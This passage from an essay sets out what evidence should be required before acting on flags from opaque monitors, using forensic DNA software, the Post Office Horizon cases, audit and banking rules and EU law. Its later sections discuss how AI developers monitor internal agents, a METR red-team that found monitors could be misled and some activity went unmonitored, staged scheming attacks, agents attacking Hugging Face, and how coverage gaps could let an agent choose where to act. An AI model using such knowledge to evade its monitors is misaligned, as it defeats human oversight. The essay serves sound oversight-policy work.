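Courts have argued for years about probabilistic genotyping, a kind of opaque software used to interpret DNA mixtures. A swab from a gun, for example, may contain DNA from several people in unequal amounts, which an analyst often can't separate by eye. The programs try a vast number of combinations of genetic profiles and weigh each by how well it accounts for the measured signal. They report a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the DNA evidence is if the suspect contributed to the sample with how probable it is if an unknown person did instead. People specified the statistical model these programs use, so they are less opaque than a learned monitor, but nobody can check a result by hand.

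In 2016, the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) accepted probabilistic genotyping only for mixtures of up to three people in which the minor contributor supplied at least 20% of the DNA. In *United States v. Gissantaner*, a genotyping program called STRmix attributed about 7% of the DNA on a gun to the defendant and calculated a likelihood ratio of 49 million. A district judge excluded the result, but a federal appeals court reversed that decision in 2021 without requiring anyone to retrace the calculation. The court cited the program's record in tests, its publications and its wide acceptance among forensic laboratories.

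In *People v. Hillary*, a 2016 murder case in New York State, the judge reached the opposite conclusion about whether the method had been properly applied. STRmix linked the defendant to the crime, while analysis of the same data with a rival program, TrueAllele, was inconclusive. The judge excluded the STRmix result because the state police laboratory that produced the data hadn't validated the program for its own use. A general record of accuracy wasn't enough without evidence that the program worked on that laboratory's data. The disagreement between the programs also shows why it is useful to run a second method where one exists, although a fault in the sample would affect both.

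Defendants have also demanded the source code, and courts have disagreed about whether they need it. In *People v. Chubbs* (2015), a California appeals court let TrueAllele's developer keep the code secret. In *State v. Pickett* (2021), a New Jersey court ordered the developer to let the defence's experts examine it under a protective order. Supporters of secrecy say validation studies test the whole program, so reading some 170,000 lines of code adds little. The New Jersey court thought a defendant couldn't properly challenge the program's reliability without independent access.

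The history of the Forensic Statistical Tool, a program built by New York City's medical examiner, supports the New Jersey court's position. In 2016 Judge Valerie Caproni ordered the laboratory to show the code to the defence in a federal case, and the defence's expert, Nathaniel Adams, found a function that discarded data from some locations in the genome. The published account of the method, which outsiders had been using to judge the program, hadn't mentioned this function. The laboratory defended the program.

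The GPU operator would learn less from source code. The code that fits a random forest is public, and the classifier's behaviour depends on its training data and the 400 fitted trees, so the operator's expert would learn more by running the fitted model on new cases. But the surrounding software can also contain faults like the one Adams found. For example, if the verifier's program silently dropped every window with a gap in the recording, neither the trees nor a published accuracy figure would reveal it. A protective order like the New Jersey court's would let an expert look for such faults without giving the operator a guide to evasion.

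### The Post Office and the presumption that computers work

The British Post Office cases show what can happen when the accused has to prove that a system is faulty. From 1999, Post Office branches used Horizon, accounting software supplied by Fujitsu. When Horizon showed a shortfall, the Post Office often treated the people who ran the branch as thieves. Prosecutors won more than 900 convictions, most in cases the Post Office brought itself.

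Until 2000, prosecutors in England and Wales who relied on a computer record had to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed this requirement after the Law Commission, the official body that reviews the law, concluded that it was impractical and that most computer errors were either obvious or caused by faulty inputs. Courts then presumed that a computer was working unless there was evidence to the contrary. The people who ran Post Office branches could hardly produce such evidence, because Fujitsu held the records of faults in the Horizon accounting system.

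Those records came out through civil litigation. In *Bates v Post Office* (2019), the High Court found that bugs in Horizon had created false shortfalls and that Fujitsu's staff could alter branch accounts remotely. In *Hamilton v Post Office* (2021), the Court of Appeal quashed 39 of the 42 convictions before it, those in which the prosecution depended on Horizon and had no independent proof that any money was missing. Parliament quashed most of the remaining convictions by statute in 2024, and in January 2025 the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on whether to change the presumption.

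Horizon was ordinary software, so a wrong balance was a malfunction, whereas a learned monitor raises false alarms even when it works as its engineers intended. Proof that the verifier's classifier was working correctly on the night of the flag would therefore not change its false-positive rate, and a presumption that computers work would not help a court decide whether the GPU was being used for training. Two lessons from the Post Office cases still apply. The operator needs access to the monitor's record of known errors, including past false alarms on similar work, and somebody should look for direct evidence of the violation. In the Post Office cases this meant looking for missing money, and for the GPU it might mean looking for saved weights or a training script.

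### What financial auditors count as good evidence

The international standard ISA 500 requires auditors of company accounts to obtain sufficient evidence that is relevant and reliable. AS 1105, the equivalent standard of the American audit regulator, the PCAOB, uses the same ideas. Relevance concerns the link between the evidence and the claim being tested. Reliability depends on the source of the evidence and the circumstances. Evidence from a knowledgeable independent source is generally more reliable than evidence from the company, and evidence that auditors obtain directly is generally more reliable than evidence they obtain indirectly.

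By these standards, the verifier's recording of electrical current is fairly reliable, because she made it herself with her own coil. But it is only indirectly relevant, because it shows how the GPU drew power and the dispute is over whether a model was being trained. The job records bear directly on that question, but the operator produced them, and both standards require auditors who use a company's own information to obtain evidence that it is accurate and complete. When two sources conflict, an auditor has to do more work to resolve the conflict.

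In 2024 the PCAOB amended its standards to deal with software that analyses whole sets of transactions, with effect for financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2025. When auditors use criteria to pick out items for further investigation, they must consider what those items reveal, including whether they are misstatements or signs of a weak control.

Neither standard sets a maximum error rate, requires anyone to explain how a tool ranks transactions, or gives the audited company a formal right to examine the tool. Auditors must, however, test information and reconcile conflicting evidence before reaching a conclusion, which protects the company. This safeguard works better in an audit, where the company usually has invoices, contracts and bank statements, than in a treaty inspection where the operator may refuse to open its logs.

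### How bank supervisors treat opaque models

Bank supervisors assess the model as a whole rather than any single output. In Britain, the Prudential Regulation Authority's supervisory statement SS1/23 took effect in May 2024 for banks that have permission to calculate their capital requirements with their own models. The regulator expects these banks to keep an inventory of their models, rank them by risk, and have people independent of the developers validate them. When a bank rates a model's complexity, it may consider how well people can interpret and explain the model. An opaque model can therefore face stricter checks and tighter limits, but SS1/23 doesn't ban it.

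American regulators replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk in April 2026. Under the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, validation includes assessing a model's conceptual soundness, which covers its design, assumptions and data. For some models, the guidance says, measures of interpretability or comparisons with other models may be more practical than examining the theory. Validation also includes outcomes analysis, which compares the model's outputs with what later happened. The guidance also calls for "effective challenge", which is criticism from independent experts with enough influence to get the model changed.

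Banks often buy models from vendors that won't reveal the code or the data. Under the guidance, the bank should still learn what it can about the design, test the model's accuracy and keep monitoring it. A bank that urgently needs a model can use it before validating it if the bank attends more closely to the model's limits, for instance by restricting its use. A new treaty body with an untested monitor could apply the same rule by using flags at first only to decide which sites to look at.

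Google took a stronger position in a white paper on the earlier guidance, arguing that tests of outcomes should come first and that explainability may not establish whether a model as a whole is sound. This view suits Google, which sells machine-learning products to banks, but it has some support because attributions have performed poorly in independent tests. Outcomes analysis is harder to apply to AI monitors. While a bank eventually learns which borrowers defaulted, the verifier will seldom learn which operators cheated, so she has to rely on positive controls and on the few cases that an inspection resolves.

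The guidance is also limited to statistical models and AI that is neither generative nor agentic, so it covers a bank's random forest but not a language model that reads agents' logs. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin from the regulator of national banks, explains that generative and agentic AI are "novel and rapidly evolving", and says the agencies plan to ask for information about banks' use of AI. Until the agencies issue something further, each bank has to choose its own controls for such systems. Even for the models it covers, the guidance is not enforceable. It recommends that banks gather evidence of a model's performance, have the model challenged internally, and supplement its output with other information. It does not give people a right to know why a model blocked their loan or payment.

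### When European law requires an explanation

EU law gives people a right to an explanation, though mostly for decisions about people. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. In case C-203/22, a mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a contract of about €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her credit too poor. The Court of Justice ruled in February 2025 that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles that Dun & Bradstreet had actually applied to her data.

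The court said that handing over a complex formula, or a detailed description of every step, would not meet this requirement. It suggested that telling the customer how far different personal data would have changed the result might be enough. This counterfactual explanation is a sensible choice because it answers the question a refused customer is most likely to ask. If the company claims that an explanation would expose trade secrets, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the interests on both sides. The same procedure could suit a monitor that would be easier to evade if its workings were disclosed.

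The right doesn't cover the flag on the GPU as it stands, because the operator is a company and the GDPR protects living people. The relevant provision also applies only to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly serious effects, and the verifier reviews the flag herself. However, human review doesn't always take a decision outside the provision. In an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA (C-634/21, 2023), the court held that producing a score can itself count as an automated decision if somebody else relies heavily on it. A reviewer who approved every flag without looking further might therefore bring a monitor within the provision if its flags concerned identifiable people.

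The AI Act adds duties for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 12 requires them to be able to record events automatically. Article 14 requires them to be designed so that people can oversee them, which includes interpreting their output correctly, knowing the tendency to rely on it too much, and overriding it. For remote biometric identification, with some exceptions, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. A second person's confirmation is weak corroboration, since both people may be looking at the same misleading image. Article 86 gives people a right to a clear explanation of the system's role in certain decisions that seriously affect them, and of the main elements of the decision.

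Most of the high-risk uses relevant to Article 86 concern people, in areas such as hiring, credit, education and policing. They don't include a monitor that reads a GPU's power draw to check compliance with a treaty. The Act can still affect a flag in two other ways. If the monitored system is itself high-risk, such as a program that ranks job applicants, the logs that Article 12 requires can help a reviewer check what the system did. And if a company uses a monitor of AI agents to judge the behaviour of the employees who run them, the monitor may itself become a high-risk system. Neither Article 12 nor Article 14 sets a general limit on false positives, but Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, and developers must state the accuracy figures in the instructions for use.

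In the running case, the customer who sent the long documents may have the best claim to an explanation. Suppose he is an individual researcher, and the operator's software links the flagged activity to his batch and automatically suspends his account. If losing access affects him seriously enough, he could ask the operator which of his data led to the suspension and what difference other data would have made. A list of 166 features wouldn't be an adequate answer, and the operator might not know the answer at all if the verifier had told it only that a GPU had crossed a threshold at 2:10.

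## What evidence should be required before acting on a flag

How much evidence the verifier needs before acting on a flag depends on what she intends to do. Answering a request for job records takes an innocent operator an afternoon, but a public accusation could drive away its customers. If she can estimate the probability of a violation and the harm from each kind of mistake, she can work out which responses a flag justifies.

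### When a response is worth the risk

Let *p* be the probability of a violation. If the verifier responds and the operator is innocent, the mistake costs C_wrong. If she does not respond and the operator is guilty, it costs C_missed. Right decisions count as zero. The expected cost of responding is then (1 − *p*) × C_wrong, and the expected cost of doing nothing is *p* × C_missed. Responding is cheaper when

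*p* > C_wrong / (C_wrong + C_missed)

Suppose we assign a loss of 1 to a needless inspection and 50 to a violation that nobody inspects. An inspection is then worthwhile when *p* is above 1/51, or about 2%. At Rahman and Tajdari's error rates, the flag on the GPU raised the probability of a violation from 0.1% to about 3%, which is enough to justify an inspection. The expected loss is 0.97 with an inspection and 1.5 without one.

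Now suppose a wrongful sanction does 90 units of harm and failing to sanction a real violation does 10. The threshold for a sanction is then a 90% probability of a violation, or 90/(90 + 10). At a 3% probability, the expected harm is about 87 units from a sanction and 0.3 from holding back. Failing to sanction a violation does less harm than failing to inspect for one, because a verifier who holds back can keep watching an operator she already suspects, while one who never inspects may never find out.

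All four costs are invented, and governments would have to choose real ones by political judgement. They would not need to agree on exact figures, because a flag that indicates a 3% chance of a violation justifies an inspection whenever a missed violation costs more than about 31 times as much as a needless inspection.

The case for inspecting is still fragile. If one operator in 2,000 cheated instead of one in 1,000, the flag would raise the probability of cheating to only 1.6%, below the threshold. The calculation also assumes that an inspection always finds the violation. If inspectors found only half of violations, the threshold would rise to 3.8%, and the flag would again not justify an inspection.

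### What would justify a sanction

A probability of 90% means odds of 9 to 1. After the flag, the odds are about 1 to 31, so the verifier needs corroboration with a likelihood ratio of about 280. Corroboration is evidence of the same violation, with errors that are independent of the monitor's.

Suppose she inspects the data centre and finds a series of saved files in which a model's weights change from one file to the next. If inspectors find such files in 90% of real cases and 0.3% of innocent ones, the likelihood ratio is 300, and the probability of a violation rises to about 91%. If she finds no such files, the probability falls to about 0.3%, and she should close the case.

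A result of 91% barely clears the threshold, and it would fall to 88% if 0.4% of innocent operators had such files rather than 0.3%. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than 0.3%, inspectors would have to search about 1,000 innocent operators and find no such files, which a new treaty body will not have done. The verifier would have to argue from what the files contain and where they came from, and the operator might have an explanation, such as that a customer uploaded them.

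She could not reach 90% by running a second classifier on the same recording of current. Whatever caused an error in the first would probably cause the same error in the second, so the probability would stay near 3%.

Which evidence best corroborates a flag depends on which innocent explanations have not been ruled out. A training script on the machine would count heavily against the operator's story about long documents. But engineers running a benchmark that performs training computations and discards the results would also need one. The changing weights are better evidence than the script because they count against both explanations.

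### Proposals for grading evidence

The operator could also have edited the files and job records before the verifier saw them. Sardianos, Pla and colleagues (2026), in *HANSARD*, design a system for investigating harm done by AI agents on the assumption that the suspects produce the record. They divide findings into four tiers:

- E0 is an account pieced together from correlations in the record. It can suggest hypotheses but does not count as evidence.
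- E1 adds a record that investigators can show to be unaltered and complete. It supports a description of what the system recorded, and advice on repairs.
- E2 adds reruns of the incident without a particular agent or action, to see whether the harm still occurs. It supports a claim about causes.
- E3 adds independent records from different organisations. Only at this tier may investigators name the person or company responsible.

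A record can be unaltered and still have entries missing. In HANSARD, each entry carries a fingerprint of the one before, so changing an old entry breaks the chain. Entries also carry sequence numbers, so a deleted entry leaves a gap. Companies have to set this up in advance. If nobody sealed the record before the incident, a finding stays at E0 however careful the later investigation is. HANSARD is only a design, and Sardianos and colleagues leave open whether companies could afford so much recording.

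HANSARD does not assign a tier to flags from learned monitors. By its definitions, a flag on its own would probably belong at E0, because it rests on a correlation between the readings and known violations. HANSARD also includes live indicators that can hold an agent's action until a person approves it, but these indicators "do not adjudicate; they gate". It would be sensible to use a monitor's flag in the same way, to hold an action for review without deciding whether a violation occurred.

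Investigators also have to say which rule somebody broke. In *Audita*, Du and Chen (2026) built a system that reports four things about each party to an incident: its duties, whether it breached them, whether the breach made a difference, and how much harm resulted. When they kept the causal facts the same and changed only the definition of the duties, 69.8% of the verdicts on culpability flipped, though that percentage depends on their test cases. They conclude that "a verdict must ship with its standard attached". Two inspectors of the GPU could likewise agree on everything it did and still disagree on whether a benchmark that discards its weight updates breaks the agreement.

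Du and Chen also simulated 300 accidents in which nobody was at fault. Language models asked to name the culprit blamed someone every time, even though the prompt offered "NONE" as an answer. Audita blamed nobody, but its perfect score is weaker evidence than it looks, because Du and Chen built the benchmark themselves and derived its correct answers from the same kind of rerun that Audita performs. The language models' failure is more informative. Before using a language model to investigate flags, an overseer should test it on cases known to involve no fault.

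*Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems* (Kareem and Çeliktaş, 2026) proposes a way to stop organisations from picking whichever explanation makes a model look least biased. Before using a credit model, a lender would publish a diagram showing how the factors behind its decisions affect one another and which of those links are legitimate. The lender would then issue a signed packet for each decision, containing the inputs, the prediction, the attributions and a fingerprint of the diagram.

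A test of this used simulated applicants and a model that discriminated directly by gender. With the correct diagram, changing gender along the forbidden link altered 43% of the predictions. When the diagram omitted that link, the measured figure fell to 1.2%, and the audit missed the discrimination. Signatures can prove that nobody changed the diagram, but not that it was correct. The same limit would apply if a monitor's team committed itself to a poor explanation.

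In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four AI Assurance Levels, which grade whole audits by how much the auditors have to take on trust. At the lowest level, which they consider the peak of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. The second involves more non-public information and a look at the whole company, and they recommend it as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Auditors can rule out serious deception by the company only at the fourth level, and neither of the top two levels is feasible yet. An auditor who reports today that a developer's monitors work should therefore state the audit's level.

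### A standard that rises with the response

Taken together, these proposals suggest the following requirements for acting on a flag:

| Requirement | Before an inspection | Before a sanction |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | The overseer knows which activity the monitor reads and which it does not | The records cover the whole disputed period |
| Error rates | The team gives estimates, with intervals, for similar work | The case holds at the least favourable plausible rates |
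| Frozen monitor | The team keeps the model version and threshold that raised the flag | The operator's expert can rerun that version |
| Positive controls | The monitor recently flagged a known violation | It did so on similar hardware and work, and did not flag innocent work |
| Intact records | There are no unexplained gaps around the time of the flag | Any gap or edit would be detectable |
| Tested explanation | None | If the case relies on one, the team has tested it on innocent cases too |
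| Corroboration | None | There is other evidence with independent errors |
| Right to contest | The operator learns what the monitor flagged and when, and can reply | The operator can examine the evidence, and somebody independent decides |

Several of the requirements come directly from the proposals. Charnock and colleagues recommend checking coverage and accuracy. Sardianos and colleagues call for stated errors, thresholds fixed in advance, complete records and independent corroboration. Brundage and colleagues want companies to have a structured chance to correct factual errors, but not to influence the conclusions. The positive controls follow from Kimpson's experiments, and the tests of explanations on innocent cases follow from Angdembay's. The division between inspections and sanctions and the operator's right to rerun the monitor are inferred from the decision rule.

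A request for records needs even less than an inspection. A flag, an intact recording and the time of the event are enough.

Error rates need intervals because a single figure can hide how close a decision is. Suppose the classifier's false-positive rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 5%. The probability of a violation after the flag would then range from 4.7% down to 1.9%, which spans the inspection threshold. The verifier can reasonably use her best estimate for an inspection, since a mistake does little harm. Before a sanction, she could instead use the rate least favourable to the accuser. The decision rule doesn't require this, because it depends only on expected losses, but making the accuser bear the uncertainty seems fair when the accuser also chose the monitor.

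Corroboration should be required even when the probability has reached 90%. A government that already put the probability of cheating at 25% would pass 90% after a single flag. Under the decision rule alone, it could then impose a sanction largely because of its earlier suspicion, which other governments might not share and the operator could not rebut. Corroboration gives everyone evidence they can examine, whatever they believed beforehand. It also protects against mistakes in the calculation, such as counting the same error twice.

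Some real violations will leave no second trace that inspectors can find, so a verifier who follows this standard will sometimes have to leave an operator unpunished even though she is fairly sure that it cheated. She can still inspect again, watch more closely or ask for further records, since none of these steps requires corroboration.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI publish

Developers' published reports on their monitors meet only part of this standard. Jørgensen and Homewood examined these reports in GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, which covers monitors that read transcripts after an agent has acted. They knew of only two companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, that had published anything about such monitoring. Both companies test their monitors with staged attacks, which are transcripts written to contain the kind of harm a misaligned model might do.

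Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag transcripts of staged attacks, and Charnock and colleagues put the rate above 80%. But later filters can discard a flagged transcript before anyone reads it, and Anthropic does not report how many of the staged attacks reach a human reviewer. If the monitor flags 80% of attacks, the filters keep 70% of those, and reviewers escalate 75% of what they see, only 42% of the attacks lead to any action. An overseer who assumed 80% would think that hearing nothing from the monitoring system cut the odds of an attack to 20% of their previous value, when it actually cut them to 58%.

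According to Charnock and colleagues, Anthropic acknowledges that it has not extensively evaluated the summarising and human-review stages, and that it occasionally updates filters without measuring the effect on detection. An auditor therefore could not treat Anthropic's published detection rate as the rate for the whole process, or assume that the rate still held after a filter changed.

OpenAI has reported that less than 0.1% of its internal coding traffic falls outside its monitoring. A coverage figure like this applies only to the category of activity it measures. For example, OpenAI's chain-of-thought monitors were not running on the evaluations in which agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI has since extended monitoring to training and evaluations in which sufficiently capable models use tools.

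GovAI points out that OpenAI's claim that its monitor caught everything employees reported means little if employees notice only obvious cases. IT Brief UK reports that in five months, no real conversation triggered an alert at the highest severity level, which is meant for behaviour such as coherent scheming. Either the agents did not scheme or the monitor could not recognise it. Testing the monitor on staged examples at that level would help show which, and OpenAI could publish the share it caught without publishing the examples.

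Jørgensen and Homewood recommend that companies report four figures: the share of model output they monitor in each kind of deployment, the share of staged attacks that reach human review, the share of those that reviewers escalate, and the delay before detection. They also want the staged attacks to resemble plausible real ones, because otherwise outsiders would learn little from the second and third figures. The four figures would greatly help someone who wants to know what a monitor misses, but someone deciding whether to act on a flag also needs a false-positive rate, and none of the four is one. Companies should also report how often ordinary work raises flags and how often reviewers wrongly escalate those flags.

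### What METR tested at Anthropic

In March 2026, METR described how one of its staff spent three weeks red-teaming, or trying to get past, part of Anthropic's monitoring of internal agents. The staff member worked inside the company with access much like an employee's. Charnock and colleagues call this the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer.

The exercise found several weaknesses that Anthropic had not known about. Some agent activity was not monitored, and some monitors were easier to mislead than they should have been. At least one weakness would have been very hard to see without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. This is good evidence that outsiders need access to the working system, since a test of the same monitor in a copied environment could have missed the problem.

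Charnock and colleagues say that the exercise addressed most of what they would want to know about coverage and accuracy. The published account mentions no test of escalation and review, so it is unclear whether a correct flag would have reached the right person in time. The exercise also covered only part of the monitoring at one company, Anthropic, whose systems will have changed since.

Future evaluators could test those later stages by placing staged violations in the normal queue and recording who reads each one, how long it takes and what they decide. This would give the detection rate for the whole process, including the reviewers. If the evaluators also measured what share of ordinary work the reviewers escalated by mistake, they would have both numbers needed for a likelihood ratio.

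### Who can enforce a standard

Most progress on access so far has been voluntary. Charnock and colleagues report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has committed the company to hosting embedded evaluators with ongoing access. This would include desks, company laptops and permissions like those of its own risk teams. OpenAI's Sam Altman made a similar commitment, while Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft have signalled general support.

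Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessments, with a detailed public report at least every quarter. The developer could ask for narrow redactions to protect sensitive information, but the evaluators would keep editorial control and say whether a redaction affected their conclusions. Serious or unresolved concerns would go to the board or a similar body, and later perhaps to government.

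They also mention, as one way to reassure companies, an exit clause that would let a developer withdraw before the findings come out. That would be a mistake, because favourable reports would be much weaker evidence if developers could withdraw whenever the results were bad. At the very least, evaluators should be free to announce that a developer withdrew.

Some laws go further than the voluntary commitments. Illinois's SB 315 provides for large frontier developers to hire a third party every year to audit whether they comply with its requirements, which include publishing a safety framework. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires signatories to have qualified independent evaluators conduct model evaluations. An evaluator could do that thoroughly without testing the monitors the company uses internally to oversee the model.

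Compliance audits are also only as demanding as the commitments they check. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18% and the highest 34%. The frameworks often used phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate", which make it hard to tell whether a company has kept its commitments. Seven of the twelve scored zero for involving internal auditors.

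The scores may be out of date, but the problem they reveal matters for any law that relies on these documents. California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a company violates its own framework, and Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what would count as a violation. A company could pass a yearly audit against a framework that doesn't specify how many staged attacks its monitors must catch or how quickly somebody must read a flag. Regulators could fix this by requiring frameworks to include those numbers, even if each company chose its own at first.

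None of these rules would help the verifier of a GPU treaty, because they apply to developers' own practices. The treaty would have to specify the evidence needed for each response, preferably before the first flag, when no government yet knows which side of a dispute it will be on.

### Cost and secrecy

One objection is that this is too much work. Out of 100,000 cases at the earlier error rates, the classifier would raise 3,156 flags, of which 99 would be right. Inspecting all of them would be worthwhile at the invented costs, since it would waste 3,057 units and save 4,950, but few inspectorates could carry out more than 3,000 inspections. The verifier should therefore ask for records first. If these cleared nine in ten innocent operators and no guilty ones, 405 cases would remain, and about a quarter of those inspections would find a violation. Only the cases that remain after an inspection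 need to meet the full standard for a sanction, so most of the expensive work would involve very few operators.

For developers, the main demands are staff time and security arrangements. Evaluators have a harder problem because few organisations can do this work, and staff they place at one company cannot test models elsewhere. Charnock and colleagues suggest standard contracts and a liaison at each company to reduce the burden. They still expect the benefits to far outweigh the burden, which is plausible but hard to verify after only two such assessments. Incidents also burden developers, and OpenAI said that the Hugging Face attack had slowed its model development.

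Companies also worry that evaluators will learn trade secrets. Other industries have dealt with this in ways that AI developers could copy. European Central Bank inspectors work in lockable offices with read-only access to a bank's systems. Nuclear inspectors from the IAEA may visit only agreed points within a declared site, and the state's representatives may accompany them. In the United States, certain senior bank examiners must wait a year before taking a paid job with a bank they have supervised. In this respect, a similar wait before joining a competitor would make evaluators less of a risk than the developer's own engineers.

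A public report can also be useful despite redactions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR states that the companies had nothing important to its conclusions redacted, except where explicitly noted. Readers have to take METR's word for this, but they at least know what it claims about the redactions.

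### Disclosure and evasion

Publishing details about a monitor can help people evade it. Developers can reduce this risk by publishing the monitor's results and sharing its mechanism only with evaluators. For example, they could publish that a monitor catches 80% of staged attacks but tell only evaluators which attacks it misses. Coverage figures for each kind of deployment are harder to publish safely, because a capable agent or a dishonest employee could use a low figure to choose where to act. A developer could reasonably give such a figure to evaluators first and publish it after closing the gap in coverage.

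In HANSARD, companies publish their thresholds in advance so that nobody can quietly adjust them later. This would be unwise for the GPU monitor, because an operator could avoid a flag by training only while the score stayed below the published threshold. The verifier could instead publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the classifier and its threshold, which reveals neither. If she later changed one and denied it, an arbiter could catch her by checking the files against the fingerprint. She should add a long random number to the files before making the fingerprint, because otherwise anyone who obtained the classifier could try every likely threshold until one matched.

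The operator could use the same method to protect its own records. Every night it could publish a fingerprint of its job logs while keeping the logs private. If a flag led to a dispute months later, the operator could show the arbiter the logs and prove that it had not changed them since publishing their fingerprint. This would not prove that the logs were truthful when written, so the verifier would still want to compare them with her recording of the current.

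### When the monitor changes

A written standard could also become outdated, because developers constantly update models, monitors and filters. Brundage and colleagues say an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. They propose that every finding state the conditions under which it holds and lapse automatically when those conditions change. For the GPU monitor, the conditions might be the classifier version, the GPU type and the kinds of work in the test recordings.

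A monitor can still be improved after it raises a flag. The verifier can store the version that raised the flag, so that the operator's expert can rerun it, and use a newer version for everything afterwards. She should log each change and the reason for it. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their safety commitments over time, and that outsiders could not easily tell this from a legitimate revision without such a log.

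The standard will also stay useful longer if it specifies what a monitor must be shown to do rather than how it works. Any monitor can be required to catch a known violation hidden in ordinary work, whether it is a random forest, a probe or a language model. Requiring SHAP values would be useless for some monitors and misleading for others.

Continuous assessment would catch changes sooner, but evaluators who spend years inside a company may come to share its views. Charnock et al. suggest that colleagues from outside the company review the evaluators' findings periodically.

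In the running case, suppose that a month after the last tests, the operator installs new software on the GPU to serve customers. The classifier's error rates do not apply to that GPU until the verifier has recorded the new software running and repeated the positive control. If the monitor flags the GPU before then, she can ask for the job records, but she should not use the old 3% to justify an inspection.
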